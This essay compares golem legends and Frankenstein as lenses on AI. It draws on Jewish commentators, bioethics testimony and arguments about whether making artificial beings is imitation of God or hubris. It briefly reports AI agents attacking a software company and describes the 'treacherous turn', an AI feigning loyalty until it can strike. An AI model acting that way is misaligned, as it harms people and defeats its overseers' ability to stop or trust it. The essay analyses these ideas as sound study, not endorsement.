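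Aish offers a more original reading of the attic of the Altneuschul, where the Prague golem supposedly still lies, as the fate of a tool too dangerous to use and too useful to throw away. It says that few if any experts want to abandon AI altogether. Some do, including the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, who wrote in *Time* in March 2023 that "We Need to Shut It All Down". If anything, the attic image supports his position, because the golem there is switched off, while the AI systems that people consider too useful to destroy run all day.

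Aish asks its readers to use AI as a mirror, to notice their own values and improve them, rather than calling for a shutdown. It says AI can serve this purpose because it learns from people and talks back to them. Jewish newspapers have drawn other mild lessons. The Atlanta Jewish Times recommends care and humility, and The Dayton Jewish Observer's *What, if not golems?* quotes the advice that we can keep our golems under control by "knowing when to stop".

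### Rosen's useful golem

Michael Rosen, an American lawyer and writer, starts from the golem as protector and reaches a much more cheerful conclusion. *Ancient Wisdom, Modern Tools* (Rosen, 2025), his essay in the magazine *National Affairs*, summarises the argument of his book *Like Silicon from Clay*. Rosen divides people's views of AI by whether they think machines are becoming independent of their makers and whether they think the results are good. He then adds two spirits from Jewish folklore. A dybbuk possesses a person and magnifies that person's faults, and a maggid inspires a scholar, as a muse inspires a poet.

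| Rosen's name for the school | Is AI independent? | Is it good? | Example | Model from folklore |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive Autonomists | Yes, or soon | Yes | Sam Altman, head of OpenAI | The golem that protects Prague |
| Negative Autonomists | Yes, or soon | No | Geoffrey Hinton, AI pioneer | The golem that goes bad |
| Positive Automatoners | No | Yes | Orly Lobel, law professor | The maggid |
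| Negative Automatoners | No | No | Noam Chomsky, linguist | The dybbuk |

Stories about spirits help explain the lower half of the table. If an AI system mainly repeats what people have put into it, a story about possession describes it better than a story about a servant. Lobel warns that a machine trained on skewed data will repeat the skew. A dybbuk, or possessing spirit, similarly exposes a fault that was already there, and the community has to identify that fault before a rabbi can drive the spirit out.

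Rosen classes the golem as an independent machine, but he also says that the Maharal could program it and that it would "autonomously fulfill his orders". A servant that does only what its master tells it belongs with the automatons, so the golem becomes independent, if at all, only when it goes wrong.

Rosen wants people to embrace AI, as he says the ancients welcomed the golem. He thinks many proposed laws would "unduly shackle the golem", and he is suspicious when large companies ask for regulation, since it may also restrain their competitors. He prefers strict voluntary guidelines that companies and industry groups would enforce themselves. He also wants developers to build in "some form of 'kill switch'", because the golem's maker could end its existence when necessary.

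The legend does not support this last step. Rabbi Loew had no shareholders or competitors, so he lost nothing by unmaking his golem. A company that switches off its best system may lose its customers to a company that doesn't. Voluntary rules are weakest when each company would stop only if the others did, a problem Harris and Raskin had made the centre of their talk. Rosen may be right that big companies like rules that hurt small ones, but that is a reason to write the rules carefully.

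The historian Arthur Herman reviewed the book for the magazine *Commentary*, and the review also appears as the Hudson Institute's *The Golem in the Machine*. He was "intrigued, but not convinced". He found the names of the schools annoyingly similar, and thought Rosen's hope that our better instincts will overcome our worse ones was no more insightful than the usual pronouncements at AI policy summits. He asked why Rosen looked for guidance in folklore and kabbalah but left out mainstream Jewish and Christian teaching, and complained that Rosen said very little about China.

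Herman suggests his own version, in which America's AI industry is the golem, waiting to serve and protect, and China is the dybbuk. Rosen had used the same two creatures to represent opinions about a technology, while Herman uses them to represent countries. Herman doesn't call for restraining the golem, because he wants "the West" to prevail. He doesn't consider that a golem built to protect one side might endanger it, although he compares the golem with the sorcerer's apprentice earlier in the review.

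### A golem that talks

A smaller group of writers is more interested in the words that bring a golem to life. Sapir (2023), a Jewish journal of ideas, opened a group of articles on the challenge of technology with *Three Golems I Have Known*, an essay by Jeremy Dauber, a scholar of Yiddish literature. Dauber (2023) calls Rabbi Zeira's question to the silent man a "Talmudic Turing test", after Alan Turing's proposal to judge a machine by whether its conversation can pass for a person's. He says *Sefer Yetzirah* became a kind of programmer's manual. In a thirteenth-century commentary, the maker walks round the figure 442 times while reciting alphabets, and unmakes it by walking backwards and reciting them in reverse.

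In Dauber's view, the Chelm golem's programming was correct but didn't allow for the consequences of too much computing power. Anyone who uses God's name to animate clay is using something beyond human control from the start. But the golem must also obey its inscription, so changing *emet* to *met* kills it, whereas telling a human enemy to drop dead has no effect. Dauber concludes that people, unlike golems, can sidestep and reinterpret words, and that this flexibility is our best means of dealing with our new creations.

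Dauber's idea that flexibility separates the controller from the controlled is attractive, but it depends on machines being rigid. Chatbots now pass Rabbi Zeira's test easily, and they also reinterpret what people tell them, sometimes when nobody wants them to. If he is right about flexibility, a flexible machine should worry him. He doesn't say what anyone should do about AI beyond using their imagination.

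*Call 'em Golems*, a 2026 post in Daniel Reeves's AI newsletter AGI Friday, proposes only that people call large language models (LLMs) golems. It appeared the week Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.7. Reeves credits the idea to his friend Clive Freeman. Special text brings a golem to life, and the word even sounds like "go LLM". Like Raskin, Reeves wants to prove the people who talk about stochastic parrots wrong, but he means "golem" as a name for a product he uses, not as a warning.

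Reconstructing Judaism's *ChatGPT Is the Opposite of the Golem*, by someone who works in AI, rejects the comparison for the same reason it appeals to Reeves. The golem could plan and act but couldn't speak, whereas ChatGPT became famous for answering questions. The contrast is weaker now than when chatbots only talked, because AI agents can also act.

*Golems, auditors, and AI* (Phil, 2026), a statistician's blog post, discusses whether a language model can want anything. Phil had been reading Pratchett's *Feet of Clay*, and he notes that golems who decide to build a king must want something. People can tell a model to act as if it wanted to take over the world, but he doesn't know whether it could ever really want to. He doesn't understand how nerves produce pain either.

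### Does golem commentary neglect policy?

In the autumn of 2026 Rabbi Max Hollander, who works for the Jewish Federations of North America, complained about conversations of this kind in eJewishPhilanthropy's *Jews are having the wrong conversation about artificial intelligence*. He writes that most Jewish discussions he has seen are about what it means to be human, or how synagogues and schools can use AI. He considers these worthwhile, but thinks Jews have neglected safety regulation. He cites the July attack by OpenAI's agents on the software company Hugging Face, and the warnings that Altman and Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, gave the UN Security Council in September.

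Hollander also uses the golem, and for him its most important feature is that someone could stop it. He wants the same to be true of AI. He asks readers to learn about AI safety, urge officials and Jewish institutions to support regulation, consider the issue when they vote, and sign petitions.

| Source | What it takes from the golem | What it asks for | Who should act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harris and Raskin | Clay that gains unplanned abilities | Slower public release, liability for leaks | Companies and governments |
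| Dauber | Obedience to written words | Flexible interpretation | People in general |
| Rosen | A protector its maker can switch off | Confident use, voluntary standards, a kill switch | Companies |
| Aish | Growth, violence, literal obedience | Self-examination | Individual readers |
| The Jewish Press | Growth at Chelm | A Jewish ethic of AI | Modern Orthodox leaders |
| Népszava | The forgotten slip | Effective brakes | Scientists and people in power |
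| AGI Friday | Text that brings clay to life | A new name for language models | Anyone who writes about them |
| eJewishPhilanthropy | The ability to stop it | Support for regulation | Jewish voters and institutions |

Hollander's charge fits Dauber, Aish and Jewish Journal's *The Real Danger of AI*, which draws on Dauber and calls lost jobs and cheating students serious but the challenge to "human purpose" more profound. It doesn't fit Rosen, who discusses regulation at length and mostly opposes it. Harris and Raskin made specific proposals more than three years before Hollander wrote, though they were addressing the technology industry, not a Jewish audience. A few articles can't show what Jews in general are saying about AI, and Hollander offers only his own impression.

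The Jewish Press calls for rules, but only for a community's own schools and synagogues. That is a reasonable place for a community newspaper to start, because rabbis can decide how their students use chatbots but have very little say over how OpenAI trains them. Hollander might still call this another practical discussion that misses the larger danger.

The philosophical questions are sometimes relevant to policy, too. Rosen describes DABUS, a computer system whose owner, Stephen Thaler, tried to patent inventions in its name. The UK Supreme Court ruled that a machine can't be an inventor, because the law requires a person. The judges had to interpret a statute, but any legislature that wanted to change it would have to discuss what a machine can create, one of the questions Hollander thinks Jews have spent enough time on.

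Hollander also offers little advice on the danger that worries him most. He recommends reading reports from ImpactBench, which assesses whether AI models support "human flourishing". These reports may help parents choose a chatbot, but they wouldn't show whether a company can stop a group of agents that has begun to attack someone. He also calls for supporting regulation but doesn't specify which.

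He does report some concrete proposals that Amodei made to the Security Council: regulators stationed inside AI companies, common international standards for testing models, and a system for reporting dangerous incidents. The golem stories contain nothing similar. No official inspects Rabbi Loew's work, and no one in Chelm has to report that a golem has started to grow. Writers can use the golem to introduce an argument for such measures, but they will have to find the details elsewhere.

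## Golem or Frankenstein

Writers who want a story about a dangerous invention choose Frankenstein's monster more often than the golem, as The New Atlantis notes. Several Jewish writers think the golem is the better choice, because its maker puts it to good use and can switch it off. Whether they are right depends on which versions of the two stories they mean.

### The novel and the film

In Mary Shelley's *Frankenstein; or, The Modern Prometheus* (1818), a student named Victor Frankenstein builds a man from parts he collects in graveyards, dissecting rooms and slaughterhouses. When the creature opens his eyes, Victor finds him so hideous that he runs away. The creature hides beside a cottage, learns to speak by listening to the family inside, and reads Milton's *Paradise Lost*. He secretly gathers firewood for the family, but they drive him out when he shows himself, and a man shoots him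 after he saves a girl from drowning. The creature then kills Victor's young brother and plants evidence on a servant, Justine, who is hanged for the murder. He offers to leave human society for good if Victor makes him a female companion. Victor agrees but tears up the unfinished body, partly because he fears the pair would have children. The creature murders Victor's best friend and his bride, and Victor dies in the Arctic while hunting him. The creature mourns over the body and says he will burn himself to death.

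Many people know *Frankenstein* from James Whale's 1931 film, in which the creature only grunts. His maker's assistant steals a criminal's brain for him, so viewers can blame his violence on a faulty part. Cruelty also has some role, since the assistant torments him with a torch. The novel has no faulty brain, and the creature tells Victor, "I was benevolent and good; misery made me a fiend." He is pleading his own case, and Victor warns others not to trust his eloquence, but the creature had secretly gathered firewood for a poor family, which supports his claim.

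The creature in the film is strong, clumsy and unable to speak, which makes him more like the golem than like Shelley's character. People who contrast the golem with this Frankenstein are therefore comparing two rather similar figures. Paul Wegener's golem film had come out eleven years earlier, and in both films a little girl meets the giant without fear. Wegener's girl pulls the amulet from the golem's chest and he collapses, while Whale's creature throws the girl into a lake, where she drowns.

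### Did Shelley know the legend?

The Forward's *Stephen Hawking's Worst Nightmare?* says that many scholars believe the golem inspired Mary Shelley, and Jewish Ideas Daily's *The Postmodern Golem* treats *Frankenstein* as an example of the golem crossing into other literature. Shelley could only have known an older version of the legend, such as the one about Elijah of Chelm, because no known printing of the Prague golem story predates 1834.

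People who read German could find that version, which Jakob Grimm had published in 1808. Achim von Arnim put a female golem in an 1812 novella, and Gelbin describes a wider interest among the German Romantics in artificial humans, automata and living statues. Shelley began her novel near Geneva in 1816, after she and her friends had been reading German ghost stories in French translation, so someone might well have told her about the golem. But in her 1831 account of the novel's origins, she mentions the ghost stories, talk of experiments with electricity, and a waking nightmare, but not a golem. The omission is only weak evidence against the idea, since authors forget their sources or leave them out.

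The resemblances between the two stories are weak evidence that Shelley used the golem legend, because both stories draw on the creation of Adam. Shelley's title page quotes the lines in *Paradise Lost* where Adam asks his maker whether he had requested to be moulded from clay. The subtitle refers to Prometheus, who in some Greek stories also made people out of clay. Showing that she used the legend would require a detail she couldn't have found in these sources, such as a word on the forehead or a body that grows every day, but the novel has neither. Its creature is about eight feet tall from the start, because Victor found that working with small parts was too slow. Shelley may have known the legend, but there is no good evidence that she used it.

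### The two stories side by side

| | Golem of Chelm | Golem of Prague | Shelley's creature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maker's motive | Help in the house | Help in the house; in later versions, defence of the Jews | Knowledge, fame and the gratitude of a new species |
| Mind and speech | Obeys orders; mute | Obeys orders; mute | Thinks for himself; eloquent and well read |
| What goes wrong | It grows too strong | The rabbi forgets to remove the paper | Victor abandons him and other people attack him |
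| Can anyone stop it? | Yes, but this injures or kills the maker | Yes, by removing the paper | No; Victor dies trying |
| Who is at fault? | Elijah, for waiting too long | The rabbi, for forgetting | Victor, for his neglect; the creature, for his murders |

The difference in mind and speech explains much of the rest of the table. According to The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction, the golem of the Prague legend lacks three human faculties: an inclination to good or evil, the soul that goes with language, and the power to have children. The encyclopedia calls the golem "the most complex tool imaginable". Shelley's creature has the first two faculties, and Victor destroys the creature's companion partly to prevent him from having children. The golem's maker can therefore treat a failure as a fault in a tool, whereas Victor has obligations to the someone he has made.

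### Singer and the arms race

The novelist Isaac Bashevis Singer, who won the Nobel Prize in 1978, made a case for the golem in "The Golem Is a Myth for Our Time", an essay published in the New York Times on 12 August 1984. He wrote it as an interview with himself, according to *Man of the Year*, an article for Jewish librarians. That summer, H. Leivick's play *The Golem* was filling an open-air theatre in Central Park.

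Singer thought the story seemed "less obsolete today" than it had a century before (quoted in Moment). "What are the computers and robots of our time if not golems?" he asked (quoted in The Dayton Jewish Observer). He thought so because people could now give their machines "qualities that God has given to the human brain", a phrase that *The Golem in the age of artificial intelligence* (Vudka, 2020) quotes from Maya Barzilai's history of the golem. Singer also had the nuclear arms race in mind. He feared that countries trying to outdo their enemies would build ever more destructive golems, which might act with a will of their own and turn against everyone.

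The first part of this fits the legend quite well, because a weapon built for protection can endanger the people it protects. But it leaves out the enemy. The Jews of Prague had the only golem, whereas in 1984 each superpower's weapons threatened the other, and neither could safely disarm alone. The second part is closer to Shelley. Frankenstein's creature chooses his victims to make Victor suffer, whereas Weisel's golem tears down houses because the rabbi forgot a piece of paper, and nothing in the story suggests malice.

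Singer had handled the problem differently in his children's book *The Golem* (1982). The rabbi makes a golem to save an innocent man, then lets his wife persuade him to use it to unearth treasure for charity. After that it stops obeying him. The rabbi's mistake is to use a power for something other than its intended purpose, even though the new purpose is also good.

### Wolpe's testimony

In May 2010, scientists led by Craig Venter announced a bacterial cell whose genome they had made in a laboratory. President Obama asked a new bioethics commission to examine synthetic biology, the field that designs and builds such living things. The commission first met in public on 8 and 9 July. Emory Magazine's *From Lab to Life* lists Venter and Paul Root Wolpe, director of the Emory Center for Ethics, among the experts invited to the meeting.

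Wolpe compared *Frankenstein* with the golem. He called Shelley's story "a product of the Christian cultural milieu", one suspicious of technology, in a remark quoted in eScienceCommons' *Fiction, facts and values of synthetic biology* (2010). The golem came from his own Jewish tradition, and he drew four contrasts, which Redfield sets out from the testimony:

- Jewish tradition doesn't condemn Rabbi Loew for making the golem, and Loew saw his work as an extension of God's.
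- Only a righteous person can make a golem, and the more righteous the maker, the better the result.
- The letters on the golem's forehead work like a genetic code.
- The rabbi can erase a letter if things go wrong, which Wolpe compared to a "safety valve" in an engineered organism.

The last contrast is the most useful for a regulator because it can be turned into a requirement. An official can ask an engineer to show how to stop an organism, but can't easily measure the engineer's righteousness. The Los Angeles Times (2006) had instead emphasized the maker's restraint. It pointed out that Rabbi Loew "didn't have to pull the plug" and called knowing when to withdraw power the crux of the myth. Victor shows some restraint when he destroys the companion, but by then the first creature is free.

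### Redfield's reply

Redfield criticised the testimony in a 2011 working paper, which he describes as a first step rather than finished scholarship. He objects first to the religious labels, because Wolpe never explains what makes *Frankenstein* a Christian story and its subtitle names a figure from Greek myth. Redfield argues that by calling the fear of "playing God" Christian, Wolpe suggests to his audience that their worries are only a habit of their own culture and that Judaism can relieve them.

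Redfield has a good point, but he understates Milton's influence. The creature reads *Paradise Lost* and compares himself with both Adam and Satan, so a Christian poem does shape the novel. Still, the creature uses the poem to accuse his maker of neglect, which is hardly an expression of Christian suspicion of technology.

Redfield's second objection is that Wolpe compares a single novel with a large body of texts from many periods and treats a modern legend as representative of them all. Wolpe also credits the historical Rabbi Loew with the views of a fictional character. Redfield relies on Moshe Idel's history of the golem. Leiman's search for early sources also supports this objection, since Loew never mentioned making a golem and so can't have considered it an extension of God's work. Redfield says that using the legend as evidence of Jewish ethics is "like citing King Arthur as evidence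 for British governance".

He also considers the argument about righteousness circular. The rabbi in the story is righteous because the Jews who told it wanted a righteous defender. Concluding from this that good people may safely create life is like excusing a scientist from ethical review because she sits on an ethics committee.

Redfield also criticises the term "safety valve", a point he credits to his colleague Roger Brent. A safety valve keeps a machine within its limits while it runs, whereas the devices synthetic biologists had in mind would kill the cell. Wolpe praised scientists for building these devices into their products, but according to Redfield they had only proposed them. The golem stories also differ on how safe the means of control is. Wolpe took his from the Prague legend, where it works. In the Chelm story, Elijah also knows which letter to erase, but the golem falls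 on him when he erases it.

Wolpe told the commission that religious ideas must be translated into universal principles to persuade people outside the religion. Redfield replies that the translation removed the story's original meaning. Jews living under threat imagined a weapon against a hostile majority, and Wolpe used the story to approve of what the majority's scientists were doing. This doesn't in itself make the new use wrong, since people have always adapted the golem to their own purposes. But having adapted it, Wolpe can't also present it as what Judaism has long taught. The golem story doesn't strengthen the case for a kill switch, which has to rest on whether the switch works.

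### Rubin on the maker's discipline

In his New Atlantis essay, the political scientist Charles Rubin accepts that the golem, unlike Frankenstein's monster, is tamed in the end. He sees why this appeals to defenders of ambitious technology, but he thinks they draw the wrong lesson when they take it to mean that an invention can be threatening yet still useful and controllable.

Rubin's main target is Rabbi Byron Sherwin's book *Golems Among Us* (2004), which applies the legend to genetic engineering, thinking machines and large companies. Sherwin calls corporations golems because the words of the law create them and can undo them. He would have the law treat them as partnerships, so that owners and managers had to answer for the harm they did. He says that wisdom lies in "knowing when to stop", and his signs that it is time to stop include inventions that threaten to destroy us and servants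 that have become our masters. Rubin replies drily that it would be nice if wisdom included stopping well before that.

Rubin's larger objection is that most golems in the older texts do no work. He quotes Idel's finding that practical uses are absent in "the overwhelming majority" of cases in a large part of this literature, and adds that in most cases the golem poses no danger either. Scholars made golems as an expression of piety after years of religious study, and the golems were usually imperfect and unable to speak. Rubin suggests that the tradition may report few disasters because so few people could make a golem and those who could submitted to such strict discipline. Modern engineers gain comparable power without that discipline, and Sherwin doesn't propose that they undertake religious study first.

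This weakens Wolpe's case more than Redfield's historical corrections do. Even if the medieval stories were reliable evidence, they would show only that exceptionally disciplined people could make something useless without causing trouble. That is little evidence of how a company with ordinary staff and a product to sell would fare. Discipline isn't enough, either. Elijah was a respected rabbi, and his golem still outgrew him. Rubin sensibly concludes that people must control themselves before they can control their golems, but they will also need a way to control the golems.

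### Vudka's other endings

Vudka, a film scholar at the University of Amsterdam, thinks the choice of story about AI affects the systems that engineers try to build and the rules that governments consider. He places both the golem and Frankenstein's creature in a long line of artificial humans that get out of control, without choosing between them.

Vudka starts with Wegener's film, in which the rabbi puts the golem to hard labour as soon as it comes to life. The golem grows more agitated until it revolts, and Vudka sees it as a rebellious slave. Many later films repeat the pattern with cleverer machines. The golem's rebellion also reminds him of what Nick Bostrom calls the "treacherous turn", in which an AI system cooperates while it is weak and strikes once it is strong enough. The comparison works better for films than for the legend, because the golem of Chelm grows stronger but never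 pretends to be loyal.

Vudka then looks for films that end in neither obedience nor revolt. In one part of the Korean film *Doomsday Book* (2012), a robot in a Buddhist monastery reaches enlightenment. Its owners want to destroy it, the monks defend it, and the robot gives up its life to keep the peace. In *Her* (2013), a man falls in love with his computer's operating system, which eventually finds human love too narrow and leaves him. This reverses Shelley's plot, in which the creator abandons the creature. The *Matrix* films end with a man merging with the machines to make peace.

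A film can't show that any of these outcomes is likely, but Vudka is right that control and rebellion aren't the only possibilities. His examples expose an assumption in the golem legend. A maker who plans only for a disobedient servant may not have considered what to do if the servant has reasonable wishes of its own.

### What each story suggests for AI

Victor makes most of his mistakes outside the laboratory. He works in secret, makes no plan for the creature's life and leaves on the first night. Later, he is sure that Justine is innocent but keeps quiet at her trial because he thinks people would take him for a madman. Before training an AI system, a developer who learned from him would decide who will look after it and for how long. The developer would also stay responsible for the system after release and report serious accidents even when doing so is embarrassing. These steps would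 be useful even if the system had no feelings.

The novel is also about what a maker owes to the thing he has made. If an AI system could suffer, its developer would have duties to it much like Victor's to the creature, but nobody knows whether any current system can. Friendship would have calmed the lonely creature, but a language model is different, and kind treatment might not make it safe. The novel therefore gives developers more reason to take responsibility for a system than to expect gratitude from it.

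People who prefer the golem will give more attention to how they use the system and how they stop it. Rabbi Loew gives his golem certain jobs and a weekly rest, and in some versions he unmakes it when the danger to the community has passed. For an AI system, this might mean limiting its tasks and tools and requiring a new decision before anyone extends them. It also means testing early that the system can be stopped. Elijah had a way to stop his golem but waited until he could no longer use it safely.

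These two kinds of advice conflict if the system is more like Shelley's creature than like a golem. Stopping a tool loses only the work it would have done, but destroying a person for convenience is murder, as Joseph's plea to Rabbi Loew in Piercy's novel makes clear. A developer who isn't sure which it has made could follow the rabbi in the Prague legend, who stops the golem without destroying it by taking out the paper every Friday and putting it back after the Sabbath. The developer could similarly shut a model down and keep its weights, the numbers that training produced, so that it could run the model again later. Victor, by contrast, could only leave his creature alive or try to kill him. But a thief could steal stored weights, so the developer would have to guard them.

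## Making a golem: imitation of God or hubris?

Most of the advice writers draw from the golem and *Frankenstein* is about what to do with a creature once it exists. Religious writers also ask whether anyone should make one. On one view, a person who makes a golem imitates God, which is a religious ideal (*imitatio Dei*). On the other, he does what only God should do, and may lead people into idolatry. Old Jewish texts support both views, and rabbis and scholars now apply both to AI.

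### The argument for imitation

The argument for making golems has five steps:

1. God is a creator, and he made human beings in his image.
2. People therefore resemble God when they create, and it is good to imitate him.
3. Rava taught that the righteous could create a world if they wished.
4. The Talmud doesn't condemn Rava for making a man, or Hanina and Oshaya for making a calf.
5. So people may make artificial creatures, and it may be admirable to do so.

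The first two steps apply to much more than golems. Joseph Soloveitchik, a leading thinker of modern Orthodox Judaism, held that people are like God in that they strive to create and are able to. Rabbi Byron Sherwin, who argues at length for the imitation view in *Golems Among Us*, cites an oddity of Hebrew grammar in Genesis 2:3, which he reads as meaning that God created the world "to be made", leaving people to finish it. Sherwin also uses a parable that Charles Rubin mentions in an essay in The New Atlantis. A king leaves his servants flour, flax and grapes, then rewards the one who turns them into useful goods and punishes the one who only guards them.

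The parable defends baking and weaving well, but it doesn't show that people may make living things, so the argument needs the third and fourth steps. Another Talmudic saying gives the argument a little support. In the anthology on Sefaria, Rav Yehudah reports that Bezalel, the craftsman God chose to build the Tabernacle in Exodus, knew how to join the letters with which God had created heaven and earth. So at least one man had this knowledge and kept God's approval.

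### Whose power makes the golem?

Whether a maker competes with God depends partly on where his power comes from. In *Golems and God*, Idel contrasts the makers of golems with Simon Magus, a magician whom early Christian writers regarded as an enemy of the faith. In one of their texts, Simon boasts that he turned air into water, water into blood and blood into flesh to form a boy. He says he did this "by my power" and that his work was nobler than God's because air is harder to use than earth.

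Golem makers combined letters according to *Sefer Yetzirah*. In one midrash (a rabbinic retelling of scripture), God consults the same book, as a builder consults a plan, and creates the world. Later, Abraham tries to understand the book alone, and a heavenly voice asks him, "Are you trying to set yourself up as my equal?" The voice lets him keep the book but tells him to find a partner. After three years of study with his teacher Shem, Abraham knows how to create a world. Idel argues that sharing the book reduces the conflict between God's power and the human attempt to imitate it.

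Some later Kabbalists saw even less conflict, because they thought a person could first unite his mind with God and then create with the power this gave him. Isaac of Acre, who wrote around 1300, held that the prophet Jeremiah and his son Ben Sira had risen to the rank of the highest angels and could therefore give their artificial man a soul able to speak and reason. Gershom Scholem had described the relation between a golem-maker's power and God's as either "emulation or antagonism". Idel answers that these Kabbalists would have recognised neither description, because they believed they were using a divine power within themselves.

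The real Rabbi Loew also wrote about Rava's man. He held that Rava purified himself, studied the divine names and cleaved to God before creating the man. The man still couldn't speak, Loew thought, because nobody can make his own equal, and even God couldn't make another God. Loew was writing about the soul, so a program that beats its author at checkers wouldn't refute him. A chatbot is harder to reconcile with his view, because he took speech as the sign of the soul that Rava couldn't supply.

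### Sherwin's defence of biotechnology and machines

In *Golems in the Biotech Century*, Sherwin (2007) uses these sources to argue that people who create new forms of life "imitate rather than impersonate" God. He quotes Rabbi Loew's statement that everything God created needs completion and repair. He also cites Menahem ha-Meiri, a medieval commentator on the Talmud, who gave more explicit permission. Meiri wrote that a person who knew how to create living things without procreation would be free to do so, because anything natural is allowed.

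On this basis Sherwin treats the calf of Hanina and Oshaya as an early case of genetically modified food. He says the two rabbis made it because they were too poor to buy food for the Sabbath, and he criticises the government of Zambia for refusing modified American grain during a famine in 2002. But the story in Sanhedrin 65b doesn't mention poverty, so it is a weak precedent for famine relief. Sherwin also compares the four letters of God's name, which Jewish mystics recombined to create life, with the four letters that biologists use for the components of DNA.

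He adds that people's horror at a new technology often fades. In 1978 Illinois criminalised in vitro fertilisation as a form of child abuse, and clinics now perform it routinely. This is good evidence that horror is an unreliable guide to harm, but it doesn't show that the next invention will be harmless, since people accepted the procedure after seeing healthy children.

Sherwin does set limits. He would not allow anyone to engineer biological weapons, and he thinks people shouldn't make things they can't control. He also requires wisdom, and supports this with the traditional system that gives each Hebrew letter a number:

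*golem* (*g-l-m*) = 3 + 30 + 40 = 73

*hokhmah*, "wisdom" (*h-k-m-h*) = 8 + 20 + 40 + 5 = 73

The match depends on the shorter spelling of *golem*. The common modern spelling has an extra letter worth 6, which makes the total 79. Wisdom is a sensible requirement, but the match is no further reason for it.

The Forward's *Letting Loose the Golem on Society's Dilemmas* quotes Sherwin asking why intelligent machines shouldn't be "a species of their own", since parents don't expect their children to be duplicates of themselves either. But he opposes the idea that machines might evolve into "postbiological humans" and take our place, because he thinks this would violate human nature.

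Rubin, in The New Atlantis, finds Sherwin's position inconsistent. Genetic engineering already treats the body as material to improve, and people who want to merge minds with computers apply the same reasoning to the mind. Sherwin could reply that repairing human beings is different from replacing them. That is plausible, but he would need a way to distinguish the two, and the idea that God left the world unfinished doesn't provide one.

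### Jeremiah's golem

The tale of Jeremiah and Ben Sira is the best source for the argument that making a golem is hubris. Idel translates three medieval versions. In the fullest, from a Kabbalistic commentary on God's name, Jeremiah begins to study *Sefer Yetzirah* alone until a voice tells him to take a companion. He studies with his son, Ben Sira, for three years. When they combine the letters, a man appears with *YHWH Elohim emet*, "the Lord God is truth", on his forehead. The man scrapes *emet* down to *met*, "dead", with a knife. Jeremiah tears his clothes and asks the man why he did it.

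The man answers with a parable. An architect built houses and cities, and nobody could match his skill until two men persuaded him to teach them. Once they knew his secrets, they quarrelled with him, set up on their own and charged less. People stopped honouring the architect and hired them instead. The man then says that God made Jeremiah and his son in his image, but now that they have made a man as God did, "the people will say that there is no God in the world but you."

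Jeremiah asks how to put this right. The man tells him and his son to write the letters backwards in the dust. They do, and the man turns to dust and ashes. Jeremiah concludes that one should study these things to understand God's power, but not do them.

| Version, with Idel's dating | Who erases the letter? | Why? | How does it end? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Midrash, eighth to eleventh century | The man | People will desert God for the makers | The makers reverse the procedure |
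| *Sefer Gematriot*, around 1200 | The makers, at the man's request | God killed Adam in the same way, and a new man could lead people astray | The makers reverse the letters and erase the first letter of *emet* |
| Commentary on God's name, mid-thirteenth century | The man | People will think the makers are the only gods | The makers write the letters backwards |

The earliest date is partly a guess. Judah bar Barzillai quotes the passage about Abraham from this midrash, but the manuscripts that include Jeremiah's man date only from the late thirteenth century. *Sefer Gematriot*, a book from the circle of the German mystic Judah the Pious, makes the connection with idolatry explicit. In it, the man fears a return to the generation of Enosh, Adam's grandson, when, according to rabbinic tradition, idol worship began.

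In later legend, erasing the letter works as an off switch. It does so in *Sefer Gematriot* too, but in the other two versions the man erases the letter himself and goes on talking, and his makers have to destroy him another way. In those versions, the erasure is a warning about idolatry.

Scholem read the altered inscription as a sentence, "God is dead", and thought it anticipated Nietzsche. The political philosopher Eric Voegelin built on this reading, arguing that such magic "presupposes the murder of God". Idel thinks both were wrong. He takes *emet* in the inscription to be a third name of God, so the words don't form a sentence. He also points out that nobody kills the first builder in the parable, whose customers merely leave him, and that the creature is the one that dies.

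Idel is right about the parable, but in the longer version Jeremiah tears his clothes, which favours Scholem. Jews traditionally do this when someone dies or when they hear blasphemy, and it is hard to see why Jeremiah would if he had read only a name with a letter missing. On either reading, the man is warning that people will forget God, which in the parable can happen without God dying.

The danger in the tale comes from how other people will react. Jeremiah and his son aren't proud and don't want anyone to worship them, so the tale isn't quite about hubris in the ordinary sense. This is a problem for Sherwin, who would prevent the sin of playing God partly through the maker's humility. Jeremiah is humble, yet the man they made still thinks the public will desert God for Jeremiah.

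### Is the warning foreign to Judaism?

Idel suspects the warning came from outside Jewish tradition. *The Nabataean Agriculture*, an Arabic book on farming and magic from about the tenth century, describes a sorcerer who made a man that couldn't speak or think but survived for a year. A king stopped him from making another, to protect the faith of the masses. Idel thinks this story, or an older one it drew on, reached Jewish writers, who combined it with their own, more permissive tradition. This would explain why a heavenly voice tells Abraham how to study the book and never objects to what he might make, while the golem tells Jeremiah that he should not have made a man.

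He may be right about the story's origin, but the fear behind it doesn't depend on an Arabic source. Jewish writers were already worried that someone might give a creature the honour due to God. In another midrash in the Sefaria anthology, God shapes Adam first but leaves him as a golem without a soul until everything else is finished, so that people won't say Adam was his companion in the work of creation. Other rabbinic stories describe angels who nearly worshipped Adam by mistake.

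The medieval writers who told of Jeremiah's man worried about playing God because they believed in God. This counts against Paul Root Wolpe's suggestion, made when he contrasted the golem with *Frankenstein*, that the fear is foreign to Judaism. Redfield quotes a similar remark by another Jewish bioethicist, Laurie Zoloth, who had come to think that only people who don't believe in God worry about playing God.

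### The weak steps

Supporters of the imitation argument rely on Rava's saying, but it describes what people without sin are able to do and doesn't address whether anyone is permitted to do it. Because the man Rava made couldn't speak, Rubin reasonably concludes that either Rava wasn't righteous enough or the righteous are less capable than he claimed. In the legend, then, righteousness is a safeguard, because a wicked person who tries to make a golem should fail.

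Engineers don't have this protection. A company can train a language model whether or not its staff are righteous, so anyone who wants to make righteousness a condition has to impose it as a rule. That rule would be hard to apply to a company with thousands of employees, investors who want a return and managers who may leave next year. A regulator could check particular conduct, such as whether the company reports accidents or keeps its promises about testing. These checks would be useful, but a company could pass them all and still fall far short of what Rava meant by righteous.

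The fourth step relies on the Talmud's silence, which suggests approval only if the author would probably have objected to something he disliked. That is fairly likely here, since the stories belong to a discussion of forbidden magic, where an objection would have fit. The evidence for the calf is stronger, because a little later in the same tractate the sage Abaye gives the making of the calf as his example of magic that the law fully permits. Nobody says the same of the man, and Rabbi Zeira may send him back to dust to criticize Rava or simply to dispose of him.

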